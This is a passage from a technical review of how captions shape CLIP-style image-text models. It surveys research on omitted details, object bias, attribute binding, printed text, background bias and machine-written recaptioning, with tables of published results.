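Cai and colleagues also tested two CLIP models trained on this dataset. They collected up to 200 Flickr photos of each concept and had the models match each photo to one of the concepts in the same group. The models did better on groups that captions often mention, such as animals and objects, than on emotions and on traits that people judge from appearance. They warn that this comparison is only descriptive. Concepts that captions rarely mention may also be rare in the images, hard to see, or poorly suited to the prompts. The test photos came from searches for the concept names, and a search for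 an emotion probably returns less reliable examples than a search for an animal.

### Tests on positions, counts, negation and time

Kamath and colleagues adapted a benchmark for each of their four kinds of detail. In the position test, the model chooses whether one household object is on, under, left of or right of another. In the counting test, it chooses a number from 2 to 10. The negation test offers four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which is true. In the time test, the model classifies a photo as showing the moment before or after an event.

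| Model | Positions | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| CLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| Best Molmo model tested | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |

CLIP's negation scores are below chance because it tends to ignore the word "not". For a photo of a red apple, "an apple that is not red" is a wrong answer, but without the "not" it describes the photo well. Since three of the four captions name an attribute that the object has, a model that ignores "not" will usually choose one of those three. The counting scores may be too high, because the test images came from LAION, which these CLIP models were trained on.

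Larger datasets and models helped little. Across 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion LAION pairs, errors on positions and time didn't fall as training compute increased. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%, and errors on counts fell slowly. Adding translations of captions from other languages didn't help either. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these details, but the model trained with translated captions was 20 points worse at counting than the ordinary one, so the two models probably differed in other ways.

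Rarity can't fully explain why models learn position words poorly. Even at 0.1% of 2 billion captions, about 2 million describe positions. In experiments by Udandarao and colleagues, a LAION-trained model reached 71% accuracy on concepts with only 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Position words are harder to learn than object names because "left of" has no appearance of its own. The contrastive loss also gives them little weight, since few batches contain two captions that differ only in whether they say "left" or "right".

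A fine-tuning experiment provides more direct evidence that the missing text matters. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version of LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples.

### Object bias

Captions usually name the main object in a photo and only some of its attributes. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, studied how this affects the embedding. They define object bias as the degree to which objects influence the similarity between embeddings more than attributes do:

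$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s^{+}_{\text{obj}} - s^{-}_{\text{obj}}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s^{+}_{\text{att}} - s^{-}_{\text{att}}\big)$$

Here s⁺_obj is the average similarity of images that show the same object, and s⁻_obj is the average similarity of images that show different objects. The other two terms are the equivalents for attributes. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80 for images of the same object and 0.50 for images of different objects, and 0.60 for images that share an attribute and 0.55 for images that don't. The bias is then (0.80 − 0.50)/2 − (0.60 − 0.55)/2 = 0.125. Most of the CLIP-like models that Schrodi and colleagues tested had a positive bias, although it was smaller in models trained on larger datasets.

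Schrodi and colleagues argue that this bias depends on how likely a caption is to name something that the image shows. The overall frequency of object words does not seem to explain it, because attribute words were more frequent in the larger LAION dataset.

Suppose dogs appear in 1,000 photos and 800 of the captions mention them, while something red appears in 10,000 photos and 2,000 of the captions mention the color. "Red" is the more frequent word, but captions mention dogs in 80% of the photos that show them and red in only 20%. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so if it gives redness a lot of weight in the embedding, the embedding is less similar to the caption in the 80% of cases where the caption leaves redness out.

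To test this explanation, the researchers varied the thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour of handwritten digits, and wrote captions that listed some of these properties. They trained five models, each on captions that always named one property, different for each model, and one other chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the property its captions always named, even when this was colour or thickness rather than a conventional object.

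In a second series, the researchers kept the images the same and named the digit in every caption, but varied how many other properties the captions listed. As captions listed more properties, object bias fell and accuracy rose. The modality gap, the tendency of image and text embeddings to occupy separate regions of the shared space, also shrank. Schrodi and colleagues also attribute this gap to incomplete captions. When an image's embedding can't closely match its caption's, training lowers the loss by pushing the image further from other captions, which drives images and texts apart in general.

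They repeated part of this test on the larger version of Conceptual Captions, deleting half or three quarters of each caption. The modality gap was smaller with more complete captions, and retrieval was clearly better with full captions than with half captions.

Across existing models, object bias had no clear relation to attribute recognition, and models that were better at recognising objects were usually also better at recognising attributes. Object bias measures which features dominate similarity, and a feature can be recognisable even if it has little effect on similarity.

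### Different images with similar embeddings

If CLIP gives little weight to a visible difference, two images that people can easily tell apart may have nearly the same embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Tong and colleagues, finds such pairs by selecting images that have similar CLIP embeddings but different embeddings in DINOv2, a model trained on images without text. The researchers then looked for the visible difference in each pair and wrote questions about it. A question-answering model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images. All the models tested, including GPT-4V, had trouble with these simple questions.

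Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, turned questions about pairs of images into captions and tested whether CLIP could match each caption to its image. CLIP matched both captions correctly for 14% of pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The score is low partly because the pairs were chosen for having similar CLIP embeddings. ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A has the same problem, since the images in that benchmark were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them.

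Models often score below chance on tests that require two correct answers, and these scores help diagnose the error. Suppose a model has to choose between the captions "a mug left of a plate" and "a mug right of a plate" for each of two photos, one matching each caption. A model that guesses at random gets both right a quarter of the time. A model that ignores position and prefers the same caption for both photos gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on single photos and 0% on pairs.

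CLIP also often fails to use sentence structure. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, compares how similar an image is to its caption and to rearranged versions of that caption. An image of an orange square and a blue triangle should be closer to "an orange square and a blue triangle" than to "a blue square and an orange triangle". To choose the right caption, a model has to link each attribute to its object, which researchers call attribute binding. A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it treats the two captions as the same.

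Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, report CLIP's scores on the benchmark from that study. On photographs, CLIP chose the correct caption 63% of the time, both when the wrong caption swapped attributes and when it swapped the roles in a relation. They then repeated the attribute test on three sets of computer-generated scenes, and CLIP scored between 50% and 56%, close to chance.

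The captions in these tests state the binding correctly, so omission isn't the direct cause. Contrastive training rarely requires a model to learn binding. If one caption in a batch describes an orange square and a blue triangle, and the others describe kitchens, dogs and beaches, the words "orange", "square", "blue" and "triangle" are enough to identify that caption, whatever their order.

### What the encoders keep

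An image embedding may preserve a difference between images even when the model matches images and text poorly, so Koishigarina and colleagues examined image and text embeddings separately. For scenes with two objects, they trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings to predict an attribute of one object, such as the cube's colour. They tested these classifiers on combinations of objects and attributes not seen in training.

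The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate on image embeddings and 99% to 100% accurate on text embeddings. Random guessing among all the attributes would give 12% or 25%, but this is a weak baseline for binding because a classifier that could detect which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. As a stricter comparison, the researchers trained encoders to recognise all the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Classifiers on these encoders' embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for text.

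Image embeddings also kept some binding information in crowded scenes. Accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. In another test, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Because the other objects included both red and spheres, the classifier had to detect the combination of colour and shape. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's usual method of comparing images with captions did no better than chance.

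CLIP's embeddings thus contain information about binding that its similarity scores don't use. Koishigarina and colleagues made much of it usable by changing the similarity from f(x)ᵀg(t) to

$$f(x)^\top A\,g(t)$$

where f(x) is the image embedding, g(t) is the text embedding and A is a matrix. They trained only A, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. On the three sets of generated scenes, this raised accuracy from between 50% and 58% to between 94% and 97%. The two encoders had stored the binding in different directions, and the matrix brought these into line. On real photographs the gains were smaller for attributes, from 63% to 69%, but larger for relations, from 63% to 82%. Accuracy on ordinary classification tests such as ImageNet fell slightly.

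Li and colleagues looked for spatial information by comparing CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen. For each photo, the models chose between two captions, such as "a dog left of a table" and "a dog right of a table". For LLaVA, they scored each caption by the probability that the model answered "Yes" when asked whether the image showed it. A pair of photos counted as correct only if the model was right about both.

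| Relation | CLIP, single photos | CLIP, pairs | LLaVA, single photos | LLaVA, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right, first set | 49.0% | 1.9% | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Left or right, second set | 54.9% | 10.8% | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| On or under | 61.7% | 23.3% | 76.2% | 52.4% |
| In front or behind | 51.5% | 7.8% | 76.0% | 52.9% |

Results depend heavily on how the model is asked. LLaVA scored 69.9% on the first set of photos with Li and colleagues' scoring method and all four captions as options. The same kind of model scored 37.6% on that set when Kamath and colleagues listed the four captions in a multiple-choice question.

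The image encoder retains the difference between left and right, but the vision-language embedding may not. The encoder produces one vector for each of 576 image patches and a summary vector for the whole image. CLIP makes its embedding from the summary vector alone, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on only the summary vector, it answered 8.7% of left-right pairs correctly in the first set, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version with the patch vectors. The summary vector could still contain positional information that the language model did not learn to use. Koishigarina and colleagues, for example, improved CLIP's performance on a spatial test by training their matrix on spatial data.

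In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing the captions did not teach CLIP to tell left from right. They fine-tuned it on LLaVA's training data, with the image encoder frozen, and added wrong captions in which phrases such as "on the left" were replaced with their opposites. CLIP still got only 1% of left-right pairs right. A stronger text encoder didn't solve the problem either. Using patch vectors with information about their order raised the score to 22.3%, still below chance. The experiments used small batches and did not train a model from scratch, so better captions might still help a model that learned from them from the start.

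Another experiment showed that contrastive loss doesn't prevent a model from telling left from right. Li and colleagues converted LLaVA into a model that produces embeddings and compares them by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, and fine-tuned it with a contrastive loss. It got 95.1% of the left-right pairs correct when it received a question about the image before computing the image embedding, and none correct without the question. CLIP has to compute a single embedding that serves every possible use of an image, while a model that receives the question first can give more weight to the relevant patches.

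These results are compatible with the theorem that optimal embeddings exclude attributes that captions omit. Web captions often mention colours, so colour binding is not an omitted attribute, and the theorem doesn't cover patch vectors inside the encoder. In controlled tests, Cai and colleagues found that attributes never named in the captions were hard to predict from the final embedding. When zero-shot classification with a real CLIP model misses a difference, that difference may be absent from the embedding, present but unused in matching, or available only in the patch vectors. A system built on the patch vectors can use details that a search engine built on the embeddings can't.

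### Printed text

Many web images contain words, and their captions often repeat them. Lin and colleagues call these "parrot captions" in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*.

Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a graphic about healthy habits for "swim parents" whose caption repeats its headline. Many captions for book covers, posters and product packaging also repeat text from the image.

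These captions are accurate, but training on them rewards a model for reading the text in images. If a batch contains ten book covers, each captioned with its title, a model that only recognises books can narrow the choice to ten captions, which leaves a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. A model that can read the titles brings the loss close to zero without learning anything else about the covers. In the earlier experiments with artificial cues in both images and captions, models likewise learned the cue and learned less of the other information that the images and captions shared.

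Printed words are often a spurious feature in object recognition. The word "apple" usually appears with apples, but it can also appear on an empty crate or a shop sign. If a photo shows a dog next to a "pizza" sign, the image embedding may move towards the embedding of the prompt "a photo of a pizza".

Lin and colleagues examined three properties of training pairs: whether the image contains text, how much of that text also appears in the caption, and how CLIP's similarity score changes when the text is removed from the image. The third helps distinguish matches based on printed text from matches based on the rest of the image, since a score that falls sharply without the text must have depended on it.

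*From What to How* traced more than 220 failures in CLIP to printed text, ambiguous words, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and spurious visual cues. The researchers looked for internal components that contributed unusually strongly to confident predictions of an ImageNet class, then inspected what each component responded to. They also measured how reliably a model gave higher scores to real images of a class than to misleading ones. CLIP did much worse than linear classifiers when the misleading images contained printed text or matched another meaning of the class name. Larger CLIP models did better, and more detailed prompts helped, especially with printed text.

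### Animals and their usual backgrounds

A model can associate an animal with a background even if captions never mention the background. *Sober Look* by Wang et al. introduced CounterAnimal, a dataset for measuring this association in CLIP. The researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and removed unclear or wrongly labelled ones. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, using categories such as snow, grass, water and sky.

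Next, they tested a small CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION pairs. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photos with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and photos with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 photos in the easy group and 5,926 in the hard group. The table gives five examples for the same model, which chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

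| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Hand | 17.0% |

Across all the animals, this model's accuracy fell 30 points, from 67.1% to 37.0%. That drop is inflated because the researchers used the same model to choose the backgrounds. Models not used to choose them give a fairer estimate. Accuracy fell 23.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP model with the same architecture and 24.2 points for one trained on 2 billion LAION pairs.

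Some of the drop may have causes other than the background. A vulture photographed against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) avoids this problem by testing on Waterbirds, a dataset that places the same birds on different backgrounds. OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Backgrounds alone can therefore cause substantial errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends this approach with a benchmark of 33 classes, including elephants and dishwashers, that combines every class with every background.

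More training data of the same kind hardly reduced the drop on CounterAnimal. ViT-B/16 models dropped 20.9 points when trained on 400 million LAION pairs and 20.0 points when trained on 2 billion. Larger models dropped less, and the largest one trained on the 2 billion pairs dropped 10.6 points. Models trained on more carefully filtered data also tended to drop less.

Wang et al. found that ImageNet classifiers were more robust than CLIP on CounterAnimal, the reverse of the usual result on ImageNet's shifted test sets. Both results are probably due partly to how the test images were selected, since CounterAnimal contains backgrounds that mislead a CLIP model and ImageNet-A contains photos that mislead a ResNet-50. *From What to How*, which used different misleading images, found CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers. Neither comparison establishes which kind of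 model relies less on backgrounds in general.

Results on CounterAnimal don't separate the effects of captions and images either, since most photos of polar bears show snow or ice whatever their captions mention. Wang et al. also fine-tuned CLIP on data with artificial spurious features and found that CLIP's loss had no advantage over ordinary supervised training. In Xue et al.'s theory, such an advantage depends on how much detail the captions give about individual animals.

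## Descriptive, varied and machine-written captions

Developers can change a dataset's text without collecting new images. They can have a model describe each image again, rephrase the existing captions, or give each image several captions. Most experiments on these changes have measured standard accuracy or retrieval, and far fewer have measured accuracy on shifted test sets.

### CLIP and SimCLR on the same images

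Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP and the image-only method SimCLR on the same images to find out when captions improve an image encoder. Both methods used a ResNet-50 and SimCLR's way of altering the training images. Matching the alterations was essential, because with only the light cropping that CLIP normally uses, CLIP's average score in the main test fell from 57.5% to 44.8%, and SimCLR's fell from 56.0% to 5.2%. Some differences between the methods remained. For instance, SimCLR compares each image with twice as many wrong answers, because it also uses the altered copies of the other images.

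After training, the team froze each encoder and trained linear classifiers, called linear probes, on its embeddings. They trained one probe for each of 12 datasets, covering subjects such as aircraft, flowers, food and textures, and averaged the accuracies. The average measures transfer, meaning how useful the embeddings are for new tasks, but not effective robustness, because each probe learns from labelled images of the same kind as its test images.

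The first training set was COCO, with about 120,000 photos and five human-written captions for each.

| Training | Accuracy on COCO objects | Average on 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with object labels | 90.6% | 47.2% |
| SimCLR, no text | 89.0% | 56.0% |
| CLIP, one caption per photo | 88.4% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, five captions per photo | 89.8% | 61.3% |

Labels gave the best results on COCO but the worst on other datasets. They were more useful for transfer when they were used to choose positive pairs. A version of SimCLR that paired each photo with another containing one of the same objects averaged 58.7%, which is between the scores for CLIP with one caption per photo and CLIP with five.

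### Descriptive captions and the size of the dataset

Captions did not help on every dataset. When the team trained on 100,000 YFCC photos with their Flickr text, CLIP averaged 34.7% and SimCLR 55.5%. With 500,000 photos, CLIP reached 58.8% and SimCLR stayed at 55.4%. CLIP did worse than SimCLR with fewer than roughly 50,000 pairs from COCO, 200,000 from Conceptual Captions or 500,000 from YFCC. The team tuned the training settings on COCO and reused them for the other datasets, which may have somewhat lowered the weakest YFCC result.

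Santurkar and colleagues attribute much of the difference between datasets to how descriptive the captions are. A descriptive caption could replace the image, as in COCO's "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard." They measured descriptiveness with BLIP, a model that can write captions and estimate how well a caption matches an image. COCO scored highest, followed by Conceptual Captions and then YFCC. CLIP's transfer accuracy followed the same order, and one COCO image-caption pair helped about as much as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

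These datasets differ in their images as well as their captions, so the team next kept the images and had BLIP write new captions for them. The table gives average transfer accuracy for 100,000 images from each source. When an image had several captions, the team trained on one chosen at random each time the image came up.

| Text for each image | Conceptual Captions | YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| None (SimCLR) | 55.9% | 55.5% |
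| One original caption | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| One machine-written caption | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| Two machine-written captions | not reported | 56.9% |
| Five machine-written captions | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Ten machine-written captions | not reported | 59.1% |

On YFCC, new text for the same photos raised accuracy by 20 points. Most of that gain only undid the harm from the Flickr text, since training with one machine-written caption per image was still slightly worse than training with no text. On Conceptual Captions, which had already been heavily cleaned, a single new caption made almost no difference. CLIP outperformed SimCLR on both datasets only when each image had several captions.

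More data also reduces the need for better text. With 500,000 YFCC photos, machine-written captions raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.8%, a gain of 3 points instead of 20.

### Inconsistent wording

Accurate captions of the same photo can use different words, such as "car" and "duffel van", or mention different things, such as the street and the brick buildings. To test the effect of this variability, Santurkar and colleagues generated captions for COCO images from the dataset's object labels. Complete captions listed every labelled object, and consistent ones always used the same word for the same object. One caption that was both complete and consistent was "A photo of a person, a tennis racket, a sports ball, a car." An incomplete and inconsistent caption for the same photo was "There is a woman."

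With one caption per photo, transfer accuracy was 59.2% when the generated captions were complete and consistent, 57.7% when they left out random objects, and 56.6% when they also varied the wording. A plain, complete list of objects did better than one human-written caption, which gave 57.5%. With five captions per photo, human captions did better, at 61.3% compared with about 59% for the generated ones. Human captions contain useful information that lists of objects lack, but the model needed several per photo to benefit from it.

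Inconsistency hurts because the image encoder can't know which words or objects a writer happened to choose. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Text as Partial Constraint*, give a simple model of this. They write the embedding of an image's k-th caption as

$$t_k = \mu + \varepsilon_k$$

where μ is the meaning that all valid captions of the image share, and ε_k is whatever is peculiar to caption k. With one caption, training always pulls the image towards μ + ε₁, including the writer's accidental choices. With K captions, it pulls the image towards each in turn, and the direction that fits them best is their average. If the peculiarities are independent, average to zero and are never longer than σ, the expected error of the average is at most σ/√K. Five captions reduce this bound to 45% of its original size and ten reduce it to 32%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. The YFCC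 results flatten in the same way. Captions from a single captioning model probably improve less than the formula implies, because they share that model's mistakes.

A larger dataset can do some of the same averaging. If it contains hundreds of similar kitchens, one caption will mention the oven and another the refrigerator. If the encoder gives these kitchens similar embeddings, training moves those embeddings towards all of the captions. In a small dataset, the word "refrigerator" may appear only a few times, and the encoder can lower its loss by memorising individual photos. Santurkar and colleagues found that adding new image-caption pairs improved transfer far more than adding BLIP captions to the same images. Extra captions for existing images are mainly useful when more images are unavailable or expensive.

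### How recaptioning works

Recaptioning replaces or supplements an image's original text with text written by a model. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, 2023) studied it on web data that had been cleaned very little. The images and alt text came from DataComp, a benchmark for building CLIP training sets. It provides pools of 12.8 million, 128 million and 1.28 billion image-text pairs.

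The main captioner, BLIP2, receives only the image, not the alt text. It can therefore describe a photo whose alt text is just "image8.JPG", but it can't use a correct name that the alt text contains. It writes the caption one token at a time, drawing each at random from the 50 most likely tokens, weighted by probability.

For the best mixture at the middle size, the team combined the two kinds of text as follows:

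1. An existing CLIP model scored how well each image matched its alt text.
2. The 30% of pairs with the highest scores, about 38 million, kept their alt text.
3. BLIP2 wrote captions for the other 70% of the images.
4. The CLIP model scored these new pairs, and the team dropped those below the score that the alt text had needed to pass. About 45 million remained.

They then trained a new CLIP model on the 84 million pairs. They trained every model from the same pool on the same total number of examples, repeating examples when the dataset was smaller, so a larger dataset didn't mean more training.

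Randomly chosen examples show what recaptioning corrects and what it gets wrong. One image's alt text described a painted wooden egg, but BLIP2 captioned it "a white button with the word more info", apparently because the web page had supplied the wrong picture. Other captions contain invented details. "2003 Mercedes-Benz C240 sedan" became "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", and the alt text for a house, "10840 SW 126th St photo067", became "3344 sw 7th st, palm beach". BLIP2 was trained on web text, from which it evidently learned to give years and addresses even when it couldn't read them from the image.

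In Cai and colleagues' terms, recaptioning reduces selection bias when the new captions mention visible things that the alt text omitted, and adds perturbation bias when they describe those things incorrectly. It also can't add details that the captioner misses. If the captioner confuses left and right, it will repeat that error in millions of captions.

Captioning the largest pool took 4,740 hours on a single graphics processor, about five times as long as training one CLIP model on that pool. The captions need to be written only once, however, so a developer can reuse them to train several models.

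### Standard accuracy

On ImageNet, the value of machine-written captions depended heavily on the size of the pool.

| Text used for training | ImageNet, 12.8 million pairs | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alt text | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| Best-matching 30% of alt text | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| BLIP2 captions for all images | 7.6% | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Best-matching 30% of alt text, plus filtered BLIP2 captions | 7.6% | 31.7% | 59.8% |

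Using machine-written captions for every image worked better than carefully selecting alt text in the two smaller pools, but scored 9 points lower in the largest. Part of that reversal comes from the images, because selecting pairs also removes uninformative pictures. Comparing the first and third rows avoids this problem because both use every image. In that comparison, machine-written captions added 10.5 points in the middle pool but only 2.8 in the largest. Adding filtered machine-written captions to good alt text helped at every pool size.

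Nguyen and colleagues also report how accuracy changes when new captions replace alt text on the same images. They ranked the 128 million pairs by how well the image matched its alt text and trained models on different fractions of them.

| Images used | ImageNet accuracy with alt text | With BLIP2 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-matching 10% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| Best-matching 30% | 27.3% | 26.1% |
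| Best-matching 50% | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| Best-matching 75% | 21.2% | 26.7% |
| All | 17.6% | 28.1% |

Replacing poor alt text improved accuracy, but replacing good alt text slightly reduced it, which explains why the best recipe kept some of the original text. This resembles the earlier finding from *SuperCLIP* that replacing all the original captions with more detailed ones made CLIP worse.

### Retrieval

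Retrieval improved much more than classification. In the middle pool, training on the best-matching 30% of alt text gave an average score of 19.7% on COCO and Flickr30K, another set of photos with human descriptions. Training on BLIP2 captions for every image gave 41.7%. The advantage on Flickr30K persisted in all three pools.

These tests favour machine-written captions because their queries are plain descriptions of visible scenes, the style BLIP2 produces. BLIP2 had also been trained on COCO, so Nguyen and colleagues left COCO out of their comparison across pool sizes. Someone searching for a watch by its model number would need the kind of detail that alt text contains but BLIP2 often leaves out.

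In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2024), Xianhang Li and colleagues used a newer captioner to recaption 1.3 billion DataComp images. They also reported better zero-shot retrieval for CLIP models trained with the new captions.

### Accuracy on shifted test sets

The evidence that recaptioning improves robustness to natural distribution shifts is much weaker. Nguyen and colleagues compared a model trained on alt text with one trained on BLIP2 captions, each using the 30% of its image-text pairs that matched best. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same (27.3% and 27.5%), so a higher score on shifted images would mean higher effective robustness. The BLIP2 model did better on 23 of the benchmark's 38 tasks, with large gains on retrieval and reading digits but only minor ones on the shifted versions of ImageNet. The two models also trained on different images,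 because the best-matching pairs differed between alt text and BLIP2 captions, and that difference alone could account for a minor gain.

Xue and colleagues' theory predicts a benefit from captions that describe how individual objects look, which many BLIP2 captions don't do. For example, "Some trays of pastries and a knife" names the objects in a photo but gives hardly any detail that would distinguish one tray of pastries from another. More descriptive captions could therefore still improve robustness, though the BLIP2 captions provide little evidence that they do.

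### Names, rare concepts and variety

BLIP2's captions match their images better than alt text does, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.251 compared with 0.208 for the same images, but they are more repetitive across the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct nouns and three-word sequences, and found that both grew more slowly with the number of captions in model-written text. They suggest that this difference matters more in larger datasets, which would help explain why the ImageNet gains shrank.

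An experiment comparing two captioners, BLIP2 and OpenCLIP-CoCa, with versions fine-tuned on COCO's human descriptions shows a similar trade-off. The team used each of the four models to recaption the middle pool, trained CLIP on the result, and counted the distinct three-word sequences in a million captions.

| Captioner | Distinct three-word sequences | ImageNet accuracy | Flickr30K retrieval |
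|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 2.7 million | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on COCO | 2.0 million | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| OpenCLIP-CoCa | 4.5 million | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| OpenCLIP-CoCa, fine-tuned on COCO | 1.8 million | 25.2% | 54.2% |

Fine-tuning the captioning model made its captions more like careful human descriptions. This improved retrieval but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 7 points. For one photo of a food stall, the original OpenCLIP-CoCa wrote "baklava , sweets , pastries", while the fine-tuned version wrote "there are trays full of different types of food." The second caption is a better sentence, but it doesn't name baklava, so a model can't learn from it what baklava looks like.

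Standard measures of caption quality can lead developers to choose the wrong captioner. One such measure, CIDEr, rewards similarity to human reference captions. Fine-tuning raised BLIP2's CIDEr score from 80.6 to 119.7 but made its captions less useful for training an ImageNet classifier. A score based on the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the caption followed ImageNet accuracy more closely.

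The losses are likely to be greatest for rare concepts. Someone who posts a photo of a night snake may name the species in the caption. A captioner that can't recognise the species might replace that text with "a snake on a rock", which is accurate but omits the name. In a dataset with 50 such photos, recaptioning all of them could leave none with the right name. Keeping the original text for some pairs, or sampling from both kinds of caption, preserves at least some of this information.

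### Rewriting captions without the image

A language model can also produce several versions of a caption without seeing the image. This preserves more names and can add variety when no captioner is available. Santurkar and colleagues gave GPT-J, an openly available language model, four example captions with paraphrases and asked it for five versions of each caption in the dataset. On COCO, transfer accuracy rose from 57.5% with one human caption to 58.9%, a little over a third of the gain from having five human captions. On 200,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, it rose from 57.0% to 58.8%.

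Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea in LaCLIP, described in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*. CLIP training normally crops each image differently each time but always pairs it with the same caption. LaCLIP stores four rewrites of each caption and picks at random from these and the original, so the text varies too. Once the rewrites exist, this adds no computation to training. LaCLIP improved results at every training-set size they tried, raising accuracy by up to 8.2 points. They evaluated it on ImageNet and 15 other common datasets, which measure standard and transfer accuracy rather than accuracy on shifted images.

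Rewriting a caption can't supply information that the original lacks. Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection and give the example of a photo captioned "Italien - Ligurien", whose building and palm trees no paraphrase of the caption could mention. A language model may also drop or change details. GPT-J reduced a caption about an island with waterfalls and rainbows to "A rainbow in the sky with a cloud and a rainbow in the water". One of the example paraphrases in its instructions had replaced people on a surfboard with a dog, which may have led it to make similar changes.

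### Longer and more detailed captions

Newer captioning models can write a paragraph about an image, but CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or about 50 words. It also compresses the whole text into one vector, and the contrastive loss does little to preserve details beyond those that distinguish the image from others in its batch.

The adversarial fine-tuning experiments in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* stayed within this limit, using machine-written descriptions of about 50 words for the ImageNet training images. The loss for an image x with description t is

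$$L = \lVert f(x') - f_0(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\ell^{\text{image}}(x', t)$$

where x′ is the image after an attack has altered it, f is the image encoder being trained, and f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. The first term keeps the altered image close to where the original encoder placed the unaltered one. The second is CLIP's image-to-text loss, with λ set to 10. The attack looks for the small change to the image that raises the total most, and training then lowers it. The attack therefore has to disturb what the description mentions, such as the setting or the colour of an object, instead of only the object's class.

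The next table compares training without text, with class labels, and with descriptions. Its last column gives the average accuracy under attack on 16 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Text | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 35.6% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Class labels | 58.0% | 38.8% | 57.0% | 23.3% |
| Detailed descriptions | 51.9% | 38.5% | 56.9% | 25.8% |

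The advantage of descriptions over labels did not extend to unaltered sketches and renditions. The model trained on descriptions scored 6 points lower on ImageNet than the label-trained model, so its effective robustness would be higher. As in Xue and colleagues' experiments on photographs, this gain would come without better recognition of the shifted images.

The researchers also removed some types of words from the descriptions or shuffled the word order. Average accuracy under attack fell from 25.8% to 23.2% without nouns, 24.3% without adjectives and adverbs, and 24.0% with the words in random order. They conclude that descriptive words contribute to robustness, but the evidence is mixed. Keeping only the nouns, which also removes adjectives and adverbs, lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points. On a dataset of textures, whose class names are mostly adjectives, removing the nouns raised accuracy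 from 14.6% to 20.8%. The researchers tested only 1,000 images per dataset under attack, so small differences may be due to chance.

Caption length seems to affect robustness separately from how well a caption matches the image. Shorter descriptions from a smaller captioner gave an average of 24.7% under attack, although their CLIP similarity scores were about the same. CLIP similarity evidently doesn't measure how much a description covers.

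The method's advantage was less clear with a larger CLIP model. Its average accuracy under attack was 24.7%, compared with 25.5% for the method without text. The deficit comes from a set of medical images, on which the model trained on descriptions scored almost 20 points lower. Without that set, the model trained on descriptions would average 24.3%, compared with 23.5% for the one trained without text.

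### Matching when valid captions differ

Different descriptions of one image can give different results at test time as well. Yu and colleagues tested existing CLIP-like models on COCO and Flickr30K, which have five human captions per photo. They searched a collection of images with each caption and recorded the rank of the correct photo. A photo could rank near the top for one valid caption and far down for another, and its rank varied more when the embeddings of its captions were further apart.

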